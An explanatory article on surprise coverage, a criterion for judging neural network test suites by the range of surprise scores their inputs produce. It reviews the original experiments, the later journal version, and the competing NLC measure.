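# Surprise coverage: scoring a neural network test suite by the range of surprise its inputs produce

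## What surprise coverage is and how it is calculated

Surprise coverage is a test adequacy criterion for neural networks, which is a rule for judging how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a system and therefore when testing may stop. Each test input gets a surprise score, which measures how far the network's internal response to that input lies from its responses to the training data. The tester then divides the range of scores into equal intervals, called buckets, and reports the share of buckets that at least one test input falls into. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) introduced the measure in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*. They held that a good test suite should range from inputs much like the training data to inputs very unlike it. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2019, and the literature usually dates the definition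 to that year.

### Code coverage and neuron coverage

Programmers have long judged test suites by code coverage. Statement coverage is the share of a program's instructions that run at least once during testing. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes, such as the true and false results of an if-statement, that occur at least once. Tests can't reveal a fault in an instruction they never run, so low coverage means that faults may go undetected. Some safety rules require a minimum level of coverage. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, cite the European space standard ECSS-E-ST-40C, which requires 100% statement coverage for software at two critical levels.

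A test suite can run all of a neural network's code while exercising little of its behaviour. The program that evaluates a network is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple functions, layer after layer, and nearly all of it runs whatever the input. The network distinguishes a cat from a truck through its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than through if-statements. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran ten randomly picked test inputs through each of fifteen networks, including digit and photograph classifiers, steering models and malware detectors. The ten inputs executed every line of the Python code in all fifteen cases, but they never pushed more than 34% of a network's neurons, its individual computing units, above an output of 0.75. In the three large photograph classifiers, the share was 1.5% or less.

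Neuron coverage criteria count neurons, or ranges of neuron values, instead of statements. The original criterion, which Pei and colleagues named neuron coverage (NC), is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one input in the suite. Ma and colleagues refined this by recording the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data. Their k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and measures the share of all these sections that the suite reaches. Each neuron also has two regions outside its range, one below the lowest training value and one above the highest. Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) is the share of these outer regions that the suite reaches, and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) is the share of the upper regions alone. On LeNet-4, a digit classifier with 148 neurons, the 10,000 standard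 test images scored 70.4% on KMNC with k at 1,000, 9.1% on NBC and 13.5% on SNAC, so how thorough a suite appears can depend heavily on the criterion.

Surprise coverage also divides a range into sections, but the range is of a single number that summarises many neurons. Kim, Feldt and Yoo wanted a measure that could also distinguish individual inputs, which counting neurons does poorly.

### The activation trace

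Every surprise score starts from an activation trace, the list of values that chosen neurons take when the network processes one input. If the chosen neurons are a layer of 128 units, the trace is a list of 128 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 128-dimensional space. The tester runs the whole training set through the trained network and stores the resulting points. The farther a new input's point lies from the stored points, the more surprising the input is. Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, compare the trace to the values that variables hold while an ordinary function runs, since a function whose variables take values unlike any seen before is probably doing something new.

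The tester has to decide which neurons to include. The definition allows all of them, but Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, describe using a single layer as typical. The choice of layer can greatly affect the results. Kim and colleagues tried to use surprise scores alone to separate ordinary images of handwritten digits from adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly and deliberately to make the network err). They graded the separation on a scale where 100% is perfect and 50% is guessing. For one kind of attack, likelihood-based scores from an intermediate layer reached 99.61%. Those from the last hidden layer reached 37.96%, because the altered images tended to get lower surprise scores there than the unaltered ones.

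For a classifier, testers usually compare a new input only with the training inputs that the network assigns to the same class. A sloppy 7 that the network classifies as a 1 may fall well within the range of all the training digits but still lie far from the other 1s. Because the comparison uses the predicted class, testers can score an input without knowing its correct label.

### Three surprise scores

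In what follows, a(x) stands for the activation trace of input x.

Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) rests on an estimate of how densely the training traces crowd around the new one. The technique, kernel density estimation, places a small bell-shaped hump on each training trace and averages the heights of all the humps at the point of interest. With m training inputs t₁ to tₘ and a bell-shaped function K whose width the tester sets, the formulas are:

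f(x) = (1/m) · [K(a(x) − a(t₁)) + … + K(a(x) − a(tₘ))]

LSA(x) = −log f(x)

An input scores high when few training inputs produced similar traces. Because the score is logarithmic, every tenfold drop in density adds the same amount to it. A density, unlike a probability, can be larger than 1, which makes LSA negative, and this later forced a change in the definition of coverage. LSA is also slow to compute because the sum runs over the entire comparison set. Kim, Feldt and Yoo restricted it to one layer and dropped neurons whose output hardly varied over the training data. The documentation of a later open-source library, dnn-tip's *Surprise Adequacy*, warns that the density estimate is numerically unstable. The library returns a score of 0 when its safeguards fail.

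Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) needs no density. The tester finds the training input t₁ that has the same predicted class as x and the trace nearest to a(x). Starting from t₁, and not from x, the tester then finds t₂, the training input with the nearest trace among all the other classes. With ‖ ‖ for ordinary straight-line distance:

DSA(x) = ‖a(x) − a(t₁)‖ / ‖a(t₁) − a(t₂)‖

The intuition is that distance from the known members of a class matters more when another class is close by. If x lies 3 units from its nearest classmate and that classmate lies 6 units from the nearest outsider, DSA is 0.5. If the outsider is only 2 units from the classmate, DSA is 1.5. DSA requires classes, so it does not apply to a network that outputs a steering angle. A direct implementation is also slow because it measures the distance from each test input to every stored trace in its class. Weiss and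 colleagues rewrote the original code without changing its results and cut the running time by up to 97%.

Mahalanobis-distance-based surprise adequacy (MDSA) came out of an industrial project. Kim and colleagues were working with Hyundai on a network that labels every pixel of a road scene, and each pixel supplied a trace of its own, which made a sum over all training traces impractical. They replaced the individual traces with two summaries: the mean trace μ, and the covariance matrix S, a table of how much each neuron's value varies and how the neurons vary together. The score is the Mahalanobis distance, a standard statistical measure of how far a point lies from a distribution:

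MDSA(x) = √[(a(x) − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a(x) − μ)]

MDSA is a trace's distance from the centre of the cloud of training traces, in units of the cloud's spread in that direction. Suppose two neurons vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A trace that is off-centre by 2 units on the first neuron alone scores 1, while one off-centre by 2 units on the second alone scores 4. Once μ and the inverse of S have been computed, the time needed to score a new input doesn't depend on the size of the training set. However, μ and S describe the data more crudely than the full set of traces does. If the training traces form two separate clumps, a trace midway between them lies near the mean and gets a low score, even though no training input produced a similar trace. Computing MDSA separately for each class reduces this problem, and dnn-tip also offers a version that first sorts the traces into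 clusters.

In *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing*, an extended journal version of the original paper, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2023) found that LSA, DSA and MDSA rank inputs in largely similar orders but score them on different scales. For the same digit classifier, they cap the range of interest at 2,000 for LSA and MDSA and at 2 for DSA, so a raw surprise score means little unless you know which formula produced it.

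The name "surprise adequacy" can mislead because it refers to a score for one input, whereas adequacy in software testing is normally a property of a suite, which is adequate if its tests cover enough of the program. The name comes from the idea that a test should be *adequately* surprising. In the 2023 article, Kim and colleagues explain that an input with too little surprise is unlikely to uncover unexpected behaviour, while one with too much wastes effort on situations that will hardly arise in use. A higher score therefore does not mean a more adequate input. The 2018 paper also uses the term for a whole set of inputs, meaning the range of scores that the set covers. An experiment showing that high-scoring inputs are the ones a network gets wrong is evidence about the score, but it does not show whether a suite that covers more of the range is better.

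### From scores to coverage

Surprise coverage (SC) turns a list of scores into one figure for the suite. In the original definition the tester picks an upper bound U, the score above which an input no longer counts, and a number of buckets n. The buckets divide the interval from 0 to U into n parts of equal width. Bucket i holds the scores greater than U·(i − 1)/n and no greater than U·i/n. For a set of inputs X:

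SC(X) = (number of buckets that hold the score of at least one input in X) / n

Suppose U is 2 and n is 10, so each bucket is 0.2 wide, and a suite has six inputs with the DSA scores below.

| DSA score | Bucket | Range of the bucket | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1 | 0 to 0.2 | 10% |
| 0.35 | 2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.38 | 2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 30% |
| 1.10 | 6 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 40% |
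| 2.40 | none | above U | 40% |

The suite fills buckets 1, 2, 5 and 6, so its coverage is 40%. The input that scores 0.38 adds nothing because the input that scores 0.35 has already filled bucket 2. The input that scores 2.40 is the most surprising of the six, but it does not count because it lies above the bound. The number of inputs in a bucket does not affect coverage either, so a thousand more inputs with scores between 0.2 and 0.4 would leave the figure at 40%.

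Surprise coverage is called likelihood-based (LSC), distance-based (DSC) or Mahalanobis-distance-based (MDSC), depending on the score it uses. Real applications use far more buckets than ten. In the 2018 experiments, n was always 1,000, and the researchers chose U by hand for each network and score. With U at 2, each DSA bucket for the digit classifier was 0.002 wide, and the 10,000 standard test images filled 460 of the 1,000 buckets. The code that Kim, Feldt and Yoo released with the paper defaults to 1,000 buckets and an upper bound of 2,000, with a note that coverage may vary with the bound. That default bound matches their LSA setting for the digit classifier, but anyone computing DSC would have to divide it by about a thousand to match their DSA setting.

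Later versions differ at the edges of the range. The 2023 article adds a lower bound L, so that the buckets divide the interval from L to U. LSA needs this bound because its scores can be negative, and negative scores would otherwise fall outside every bucket. For Chauffeur, a steering model, the article places the whole LSA range between −70 and 0, where the original formula has no buckets. dnn-tip offers an optional overflow bucket for scores above the limit. With that option on, the input at 2.40 in the example would fill a bucket. The lowest bucket excludes its lower edge, so an exact copy of a training input, which has a DSA of 0, fills no bucket. For these reasons, two tools may report different surprise coverage for the same scores.

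*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, lists a later variant based on local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how many directions the data spread in around a point. It also lists top-n surprise coverage, which concentrates on the buckets with the highest scores. The survey classes the original versions as "gray-box" criteria, meaning that the tester must be able to read the neurons' outputs but doesn't need access to the weights. The tester also needs the training data, or at least stored traces of it, so outsiders can't use the measure on many networks that they can reach only through a web service.

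### Differences from code coverage

Kim and colleagues themselves caution that "coverage" means something different here from what it means for code, and they give two reasons.

Surprise coverage has no natural finite set of targets, because an input can in principle be arbitrarily surprising. A program, by contrast, has a definite list of statements before anyone writes a test, and full coverage means having run them all. Very high surprise scores may also come from inputs that have nothing to do with the task, such as the paper's example of a picture of a traffic sign given to a classifier of animal photographs. The upper bound excludes these scores. Kim, Feldt and Yoo point to a precedent in path coverage, the share of routes through a program that the tests follow. A loop can make the number of routes infinite, so testers limit it with a parameter. The comparison is fair up to a point,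 but the limit on paths still leaves a list of definite routes through an actual program, whereas a surprise bucket is an interval on a scale that the tester laid out. Full surprise coverage means that the tests include at least one input in every bucket, given the tester's choice of upper bound and bucket width, and the definition doesn't guarantee that a realistic input exists for each one.

The other reason is that each input has only one surprise score, so it can fill at most one bucket. A suite of m inputs can therefore fill at most m buckets, and with n = 1,000 buckets, a suite of 200 inputs cannot exceed 20% coverage. By contrast, a single test of an ordinary program may run thousands of statements, and under KMNC a single input can reach one section for every neuron, up to 148 sections on LeNet-4.

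Because each input falls into only one bucket, a test is redundant whenever another test falls into the same bucket. The smallest set of tests with the same surprise coverage therefore contains any one input from each filled bucket. With code coverage, finding the smallest set is a hard combinatorial problem, known as set cover, because the tests overlap in complicated ways. In the example above, four inputs would be enough, and the coverage would be the same whether the input kept from bucket 2 was the one at 0.35 or the one at 0.38. Kim, Feldt and Yoo accordingly describe redundancy as a weaker notion here than in structural coverage. Two inputs in the same bucket may have nothing in common except a similar distance from the training data. For example, a blurred 3 and a 7 with an extra stroke may share a bucket, in which case either could replace the other without changing the coverage.

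### Adding and reordering tests

Surprise coverage never falls when a suite grows. A new input fills at most one more bucket and empties none, so coverage either stays the same or rises by 1/n. Statement coverage never falls either, but a suite's average surprise can. For example, adding an input with a surprise of 0.15 to a suite of highly surprising inputs lowers the average.

Order doesn't affect the total either, because F(X) depends only on which inputs are in the suite. The six-input example ends at 40% in any order. But order does affect how much each input appears to add. Of the inputs at 0.35 and 0.38, whichever runs first adds 10 percentage points and the other adds nothing. As the suite grows, the gain from adding a given input can shrink but never increase, because a full bucket stays full.

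Both properties hold only while the trained network, the training data, the layer, the formula for the score, the bounds and the number of buckets stay fixed. Weiss and colleagues found that surprise scores can be highly sensitive to the random elements of training, such as the starting values of the weights, even when the retrained networks are about equally accurate. Retraining alone may therefore change how many buckets the same suite fills.

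## The case for surprise coverage as a measure of test suites

A tester who measures test suites by surprise coverage needs a reason to believe that suites that fill more buckets are better. Kim and colleagues argued for this in the 2018 paper and reported two experiments. In one, they added altered inputs to a suite and recorded how much its coverage rose. In the other, they retrained networks on images from narrower and wider ranges of surprise and checked whether the wider ranges gave better results.

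### The argument for systematic variety

The argument begins with an old idea in software testing, that a varied set of tests finds more faults than a set of similar ones because similar inputs tend to exercise the same parts of a program. As evidence, the 2018 paper cites *Test Set Diameter* (2015), in which Feldt, Poulding and colleagues report experiments on ordinary software. They measured the variety of a set of inputs by how poorly the inputs compressed together, since inputs with much in common compress well. They picked varied sets and random sets from the same pools of 250 inputs. On a C program with planted faults, the varied sets needed 27 to 45% fewer tests than the random sets to find the same share of the faults.

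Part of this method's benefit came from its tendency to pick the longest inputs first, because long inputs exercise more code whatever their variety. But when Feldt and colleagues allowed only inputs of similar length, the varied sets still needed fewer tests than the random sets to reach a given level of code coverage in all three Java libraries tested, so variety itself seems to help in programs of this kind. However, the result on faults comes from a single program, and none of the programs was a neural network.

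Kim and colleagues argued that the variety of a test suite means more when it is measured against the training data, because a network is more likely to err on inputs unlike those it learned from. A digit classifier has trained on thousands of clear 1s and clear 8s, so testing it on one of each is a weak test, even though the two look very different. The objection to KMNC and NBC, which also use the training data, was that they record whether a neuron has left its training range but not how far it has gone.

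The upper bound discourages testers from simply collecting the strangest inputs available, as they might if unfamiliar inputs cause the most errors. Kim and colleagues cited earlier work by Poulding and Feldt on ordinary software, in which more distant inputs were more likely to make programs raise errors but might be less relevant for testing. Below the bound, Kim and colleagues wanted a suite to be "systematically diversified", with inputs at every level of surprise from the familiar to the adversarial.

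The 2018 paper presents the need for familiar inputs mostly as an intuition. Two of its three authors gave a fuller reason eight years later in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026), which criticises a rival coverage measure. They pointed out that a suite of only edge cases may reveal many faults and still leave most ordinary behaviour untested. Attack methods also can't generate every kind of error-revealing input, and they miss ordinary images that happen to be tricky. The paper recommends a mixture of ordinary, boundary, corner and adversarial cases. Surprise coverage fits this advice fairly well, since a suite needs both familiar and strange inputs to cover the range of surprise.

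The same paper distinguishes coverage from both variety and the ability to reveal faults. Kim and colleagues were less careful in 2018, when they described a set with high surprise coverage as diverse, which doesn't quite follow from the definition. The argument supports having inputs at every level of surprise, but it doesn't show that one input per level is enough, and surprise coverage gives full credit for one. For example, a suite for a digit classifier could fill all its low-surprise buckets with images of the digit 1.

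### Adding altered inputs step by step

Kim and colleagues ran the coverage experiment partly to check what surprise coverage measures. They reasoned that if it did not rise and fall with the existing neuron coverage criteria, it might be tracking something other than variety. They used two classifiers, one for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and one for small photographs of objects in ten classes (CIFAR-10). For each, they started with the 10,000 standard test images and added adversarial examples 1,000 at a time, using five attack methods (FGSM, BIM-A, BIM-B, JSMA and C&W), until the suite held 15,000 images.

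They also tested two steering models, Dave-2 and Chauffeur, starting from 5,614 road images. Dave-2 received 700 altered images at each step, first with one black rectangle over the scene, then with several, then with changed lighting. Chauffeur received three batches of 1,000 images with random combinations of changes such as rotation, blur and contrast. DSC needs classes, so only LSC applies to the steering models.

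| Network and measure | Original images | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LSC | 29.5% | 34.9% | 37.1% | 56.3% | 61.9% | 62.0% |
| MNIST, DSC | 46.0% | 56.1% | 65.0% | 67.2% | 70.9% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10, LSC | 46.2% | 54.7% | 55.8% | 57.7% | 61.1% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10, DSC | 66.2% | 70.1% | 70.6% | 80.9% | 83.4% | 84.1% |
| Dave-2, LSC | 30.0% | 42.0% | 42.0% | 76.0% | – | – |
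| Chauffeur, LSC | 48.9% | 53.5% | 56.1% | 58.4% | – | – |

Surprise coverage rose at every step but one. KMNC, NBC and SNAC also rose over the experiment, while NC hardly changed (from 42.7% to 45.5% on MNIST). Kim and colleagues concluded that surprise coverage correlates with the other criteria, except NC. They gave no correlation coefficient, so the conclusion rests on the figures rising together.

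That is weak evidence, because each suite contained the whole of the previous one, and none of these measures can fall when a suite grows, whatever the new inputs are like. Even a coefficient calculated from these totals would probably be high. There was also no comparison suite that grew by the same number of unaltered images, so the design can't separate the effect of stranger inputs from the effect of more inputs.

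The size of each rise is more informative, but the measures agree less well on it. On MNIST, the BIM-B images raised LSC by 19.2 percentage points and DSC by only 2.2. On CIFAR-10, the same attack raised DSC by 10.3 points and LSC by only 1.9. SNAC rose by more than 33 points in both cases. On Dave-2, the lighting changes raised LSC by 34.0 points and SNAC by 2.6, while the single rectangles raised LSC by 12.0 points and SNAC by 9.6. LSC and SNAC therefore give opposite rankings of how much these two batches added to the suite.

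The last MNIST step is also awkward for the proponents, because the suite gained hundreds of error-revealing inputs and LSC barely changed. Adding a thousand C&W images raised it by 0.1 points, or one bucket, although the network misclassified about 91% of the images this attack produced. The rise may have been small because the C&W images were added last, when earlier attacks had already filled many buckets, and because they tend to get low LSA scores at the last hidden layer, which was used here.

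A nested design is still useful for measuring sensitivity, and Kim and colleagues recommend it for this purpose in the 2026 paper. If one suite contains another, the larger is clearly the stronger, and a good criterion should score it higher. The 2018 experiment therefore shows that surprise coverage responds to altered inputs. The design did not guarantee this, since NC did not change at all when the BIM-B and JSMA images were added to the MNIST suite. But the response is not very surprising. Other results in the 2018 paper had already shown that most adversarial examples score higher than natural inputs, so many of them would land in upper buckets that the natural inputs had left empty.

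### Retraining on narrow and wide ranges of surprise

The retraining experiment was closer to practical use because it tested whether surprise scores can help choose inputs that improve a network. For each network and type of altered image, Kim and colleagues defined four overlapping ranges of scores, which all started at 0 and extended a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the way to the upper bound. From each range they drew 100 altered images at random, trained the network on them for five more epochs (passes through the data), and measured its performance on all the images of that type. They did this 20 times per range and averaged the results.

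Combining two classifiers, five attacks and two surprise scores (LSA and DSA) gave 20 configurations. Dave-2 added three more, one for each of its three kinds of alteration, all using LSA. Chauffeur is missing because the researchers could not resume its training. They expected the wider ranges of surprise to supply more varied samples and therefore produce better networks.

The full range gave the best average result in 13 of the 23 configurations. If the range made no difference, each of the four ranges would give the best average in about six, so the count favours the full range, although the configurations share networks and images and so are not independent trials. The pattern is mixed, as some of the classifiers' accuracy figures show.

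| Configuration | Before retraining | Lowest quarter | Lower half | Lower three quarters | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DSA, FGSM | 11.65% | 15.60% | 19.67% | 26.37% | 27.69% |
| CIFAR-10, LSA, C&W | 0.31% | 34.38% | 42.99% | 45.58% | 45.74% |
| MNIST, LSA, C&W | 8.92% | 92.51% | 92.55% | 92.41% | 92.56% |
| MNIST, LSA, FGSM | 11.65% | 25.81% | 28.45% | 29.66% | 23.70% |
| CIFAR-10, DSA, FGSM | 6.13% | 14.86% | 14.64% | 13.81% | 13.12% |

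The paper's best-known result, an improvement of "up to 77.5%", comes from the top row. This is a relative gain: accuracy rose from 15.60% to 27.69%, or about 12 percentage points. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 28.69%, but only the table's 27.69% produces 77.5%.) The baseline is the network retrained on the lowest quarter, and the original network scored 11.65%. Even after the best retraining, the network misclassified 72% of the FGSM images. Kim and colleagues set aside a larger gain, from 9.40% to 40.94% for BIM-B on MNIST with DSA, because they suspected it was an outlier.

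The proponents' best support is probably the result for CIFAR-10 against C&W, which improved by more than 11 points from the narrowest range to the widest. Most of that gain came from widening the range from a quarter to a half. But in seven of the full range's 13 wins, its margin over the next best range was less than 0.2 points. On MNIST with LSA against C&W, the margin was 0.01 points, while the results of the 20 full-range runs had a standard deviation of 0.77.

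The full range did worst in the last two rows of the table. For FGSM on MNIST, which appears twice, it was the best choice with DSA but the worst with LSA. On CIFAR-10 with DSA, accuracy against FGSM fell each time the range widened. The full range was not the best for any of the three Dave-2 alterations, and for the lighting changes it gave the largest steering error of the four ranges. Retraining mattered far more than the choice of range. On images with a single rectangle, it reduced Dave-2's mean squared error from 0.42 to between 0.054 and 0.059 for all four ranges.

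These results are also hard to use as support for surprise coverage because Kim and colleagues varied the range they sampled from but did not measure the coverage of the sets they drew. With 1,000 buckets, a set of 100 images can cover at most 10%, and two sets from the same range may cover quite different amounts. Widening the range also tends to raise the average surprise of the sample. Since no sample came only from the top of the range, a better result could be due entirely to higher surprise rather than greater variety.

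The full range won most often, but that is odd evidence that surprise scores help in choosing images. A random draw from the full range is the same as a random draw from all the altered images, apart from any that score above the upper bound, so the scores did the least to guide the choice there. The researchers then tested each network on all the images of the same type, which gave representative samples an advantage. A simple explanation of the 13 wins is that leaving out the more surprising images makes a sample less representative. Showing that coverage itself was responsible would have required samples with the same average surprise but different measured coverage.

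### The same experiments in the 2023 article

The journal version keeps the argument for systematic variety almost unchanged and repeats both experiments on a larger scale. It adds MDSC and two more image datasets, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (objects in 100 classes). In the coverage experiment, adding altered inputs to the suite again raises surprise coverage for every network.

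| Network | LSC, first and last suite | DSC, first and last suite | MDSC, first and last suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34.1% to 71.0% | 46.0% to 74.2% | 53.5% to 82.2% |
| SVHN | 43.3% to 78.0% | 48.1% to 63.7% | 44.0% to 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.3% to 80.0% | 64.8% to 80.3% | 31.1% to 72.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.9% to 22.2% | 62.6% to 67.8% | 16.4% to 23.0% |
| Dave-2 | 38.8% to 61.0% | – | 45.2% to 73.5% |
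| Chauffeur | 47.2% to 55.8% | – | 49.5% to 57.7% |

Kim and colleagues repeated the claim of correlation and added that surprise coverage is more sensitive to new inputs than the neuron coverage criteria. They counted a step as a rise if coverage rose by at least 0.1 percentage points. By that standard, the three versions of surprise coverage rose at 68 of 69 steps, and the four neuron criteria rose at 79 of 100. NC accounted for 13 of the 21 steps where the neuron criteria did not rise.

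The threshold of 0.1 points, which the researchers called arbitrary, happens to suit surprise coverage. With 1,000 buckets, one bucket is 0.1 points, so a step counts as a rise if just one of the added images lands in an empty bucket. KMNC moves in much finer steps because it counts sections across all the neurons. On the MNIST network, which has 788 neurons, KMNC rose by 0.04 points at the last step, which counted as no rise even though the added images reached about 300 new sections. SNAC often rose further than surprise coverage did, for example from 13.2% to 69.8% on MNIST. Surprise coverage was "more sensitive" only in that it counted as rising at almost every step, which is a fairly modest advantage.

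Comparing the two versions also gives a first indication of how much the settings matter. The BIM-B images raised LSC on CIFAR-10 by 1.9 points in 2018 and by 39.1 points in 2023. Kim and colleagues had moved to a deeper layer and changed the score range from [0, 100] to [−200, 400], and the trained network was slightly different too. A tester would have drawn very different conclusions about how much the same type of attack added to the suite.

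For retraining, the article reports that the full range was best in 39 of 66 configurations. Its tables contain only 63, because there were no JSMA images for CIFAR-100, and the full range is best in 36 of those. That share, about 57%, is the same as in 2018, but individual results often changed. The full range was best in none of the Dave-2 configurations in 2018 and in all six in 2023. For MNIST with LSA against C&W, accuracy after retraining was about 92% in 2018 and between 12% and 15% in 2023. A gap of nearly 80 points between two versions of the same experiment makes it hard to trust differences of a point or two between ranges.

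Some of the wins in the later count are not improvements. In nine of the 12 CIFAR-100 configurations, no range produced a better network than the original. Against BIM-A, for instance, the original network scored 44.36% and the best retrained one 41.34%, so the winning range was the one that lowered the score least.

Kim and colleagues revised their conclusion accordingly. They found no consistent pattern across ranges, attacks and scores, described the effects as mostly small, and wrote that they "caution against only using SA to guide retraining". The 77.5% figure no longer appears in the abstract. They explain that a high score shows that an input is unlike the training data, which doesn't make it the input the network most needs to learn from. The article keeps the 2018 sentence that surprise coverage "can still guide test input selection", but its conclusion discusses only the scores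 of single inputs.

Other researchers have mostly checked other uses of the scores. Weiss and colleagues reproduced the part of the 2018 work on MNIST that detects adversarial and corrupted images, but did not repeat the coverage or retraining experiments. They also found that the papers using surprise adequacy as a baseline used it for purposes such as choosing or ordering inputs, rather than for judging whole suites. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025), which proposes a competing measure, states that, as far as its authors know, researchers have studied surprise coverage only with adversarial data. That claim is too strong, since the steering experiments used rectangles, lighting changes and rotations, but it is true of every step in the classifier experiments above. In those experiments, Kim and colleagues never added a further batch of natural inputs, which a tester collecting new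 data would usually have.

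## Whether a coverage measure should have buckets at all

Dividing a continuous scale into buckets loses information. With buckets 0.2 wide, surprise scores of 0.21 and 0.39 count as the same, while 0.39 and 0.41 count as different. In the 2018 paper, Kim and colleagues made much the same objection to the neuron coverage criteria, which they called "fundamentally discretisations" that make no use of the continuous nature of neuron outputs. But they also divided their own surprise scores into buckets. Other researchers soon made the same objection to surprise coverage and proposed a measure without buckets.

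### Eight requirements for a coverage measure

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, set out eight requirements for a coverage measure and marked twelve existing measures against them. Their paper appeared at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2023. The three versions of surprise coverage received these marks:

| Requirement | LSC | DSC | MDSC |
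|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the continuous output of a neuron precisely | No | No | No |
| Captures how neurons vary together | No | No | No |
| Analyses how a layer's outputs are distributed | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Takes account of dense and sparse regions of outputs | Partly | No | No |
| Can use knowledge from the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Allows fast computation with matrices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
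| Updates cheaply when a new input arrives | No | No | Yes |
| Has no settings to tune | No | No | No |

All three versions fail on continuous outputs because they sort distances into buckets. They also fail on settings because the tester has to choose an upper bound and a number of buckets, and Yuan and colleagues found the results sensitive to both. All three get partial credit on distribution because surprise coverage responds to how widely a layer's outputs spread. LSC also gets partial credit on density because it is built on a density estimate.

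The marks for fast updates reflect how slowly LSC and DSC compare inputs with stored traces. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, DSC took 432.5 seconds, LSC 37.3 and MDSC 14.3. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, DSC needed more than 12 hours for a single suite. Yuan and colleagues could not run MDSC on ImageNet because it stores a separate covariance matrix for each class.

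"Partly" would have been a fairer mark than a fail for MDSC on how neurons vary together, because its covariance matrix reflects which neurons rise and fall together in the training data. Yuan and colleagues reply that this matrix stays fixed during testing. That is a real difference, since the matrix can reveal that one input breaks the usual pattern but doesn't measure how the whole suite affects that pattern.

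To show why distributions matter, Yuan and colleagues built three models around the same small network, whose last layer had only two neurons. One model generated random digits, one generated digits of a requested class, and one classified digits. The two neurons' outputs formed separate regions for different digits in the first and third models, but not in the second. A measure based only on the range of each neuron's output could easily miss this difference.

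Researchers who propose both a list of requirements and the only measure that meets all of them have an obvious interest in what the list includes. The list also leaves out what happens to the score when the suite grows and when testing can stop, both of which a tester would want to know.

### NLC, a measure without buckets

Yuan and colleagues proposed neural coverage (NLC), which scores a suite by how widely it spreads the neurons' outputs. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs, which is their average squared distance from the mean. For two neurons it also uses their covariance, which is positive if their outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises.

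For a layer of m neurons, these numbers form a covariance matrix Σ, with the variances on the diagonal and the covariances everywhere else. The layer's score is the average size of the entries, ignoring minus signs:

NLC(layer) = (1/m²) · (sum of |Σᵢⱼ| over all i and j)

If a layer has two neurons with variances of 4 and 9 and a covariance of −3, its score is (4 + 9 + 3 + 3) / 4, or 4.75. The network's score is the sum of its layers' scores. The tester doesn't choose a threshold, a bucket width, an upper bound or a layer.

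Yuan and colleagues deliberately gave NLC no maximum because they thought a full score could mislead. On ResNet50, the CIFAR-10 training images alone can bring neuron coverage to 100% at a threshold of 0.2, after which the measure can't guide the choice of further tests. They advise pushing NLC as high as possible and treating a value that has stopped rising as a sign that the tests have explored nearly all of the network's behaviour.

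A continuous score can help a program that generates tests. Yuan and colleagues started from 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, altered them repeatedly and kept the altered images that raised NLC. ResNet50 misclassified 8,716 of the 10,000 images this produced, compared with 4,730 of 10,000 produced by random alterations. Such a program doesn't need the score to have a known maximum, because it can run until it has used up its computing budget, which Guo and colleagues list as one of the usual stopping conditions.

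Variance, however, can fall when a tester adds inputs, which is awkward for a coverage measure. Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by updating NLC only when a new input raises it and discarding the input otherwise.

### Monotonicity, order independence and a known maximum

The principle that extra tests should never lower a suite's rating is much older than neural network testing. *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy* (Weyuker, 1986) made it an axiom called monotonicity. If a set of tests is adequate for a program, any larger set containing it is adequate too, since unnecessary tests can't make a program less well tested.

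Kim and colleagues argue in their 2026 reply to Yuan and colleagues that NLC breaks this rule, and that the repair breaks another. Suppose two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in some neuron. The mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100) / 2 = 100. Adding two tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5, even though the larger suite is no worse than the smaller one and may be better if the new inputs are interesting boundary cases.

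Discarding inputs that lower the variance keeps the score from falling, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. The first two rows below are Kim and colleagues' example, and the third applies the same rule to another order.

| Order of the outputs | Outputs kept | Final variance |
|---|---|---|
| +10, −10, +5, −5 | +10, −10 | 100 |
| +5, −5, +10, −10 | All four | 62.5 |
| +10, +5, −10, −5 | +10, +5, −10 | 72.2 |

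The same four tests get three different scores. A tester who reports 62.5 and one who reports 100 may have run identical suites.

Kim and colleagues measured the effect by shuffling the standard test images 20 times for each of three classifiers on two datasets and comparing the lowest NLC with the highest. The lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on ImageNet, where VGG16 had the largest drop. Without shuffling, the score did not vary.

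Reordering the tests would not reverse most of the differences between suites that Yuan and colleagues reported for image classifiers, because those differences were far larger than 10%. But for an image generator trained on ImageNet, halving the number of inputs lowered NLC by only 8%. If order matters as much there as it does for the classifiers, it could produce a difference of that size by itself. The dependence on order would also be a problem for a team that wanted to set a minimum score.

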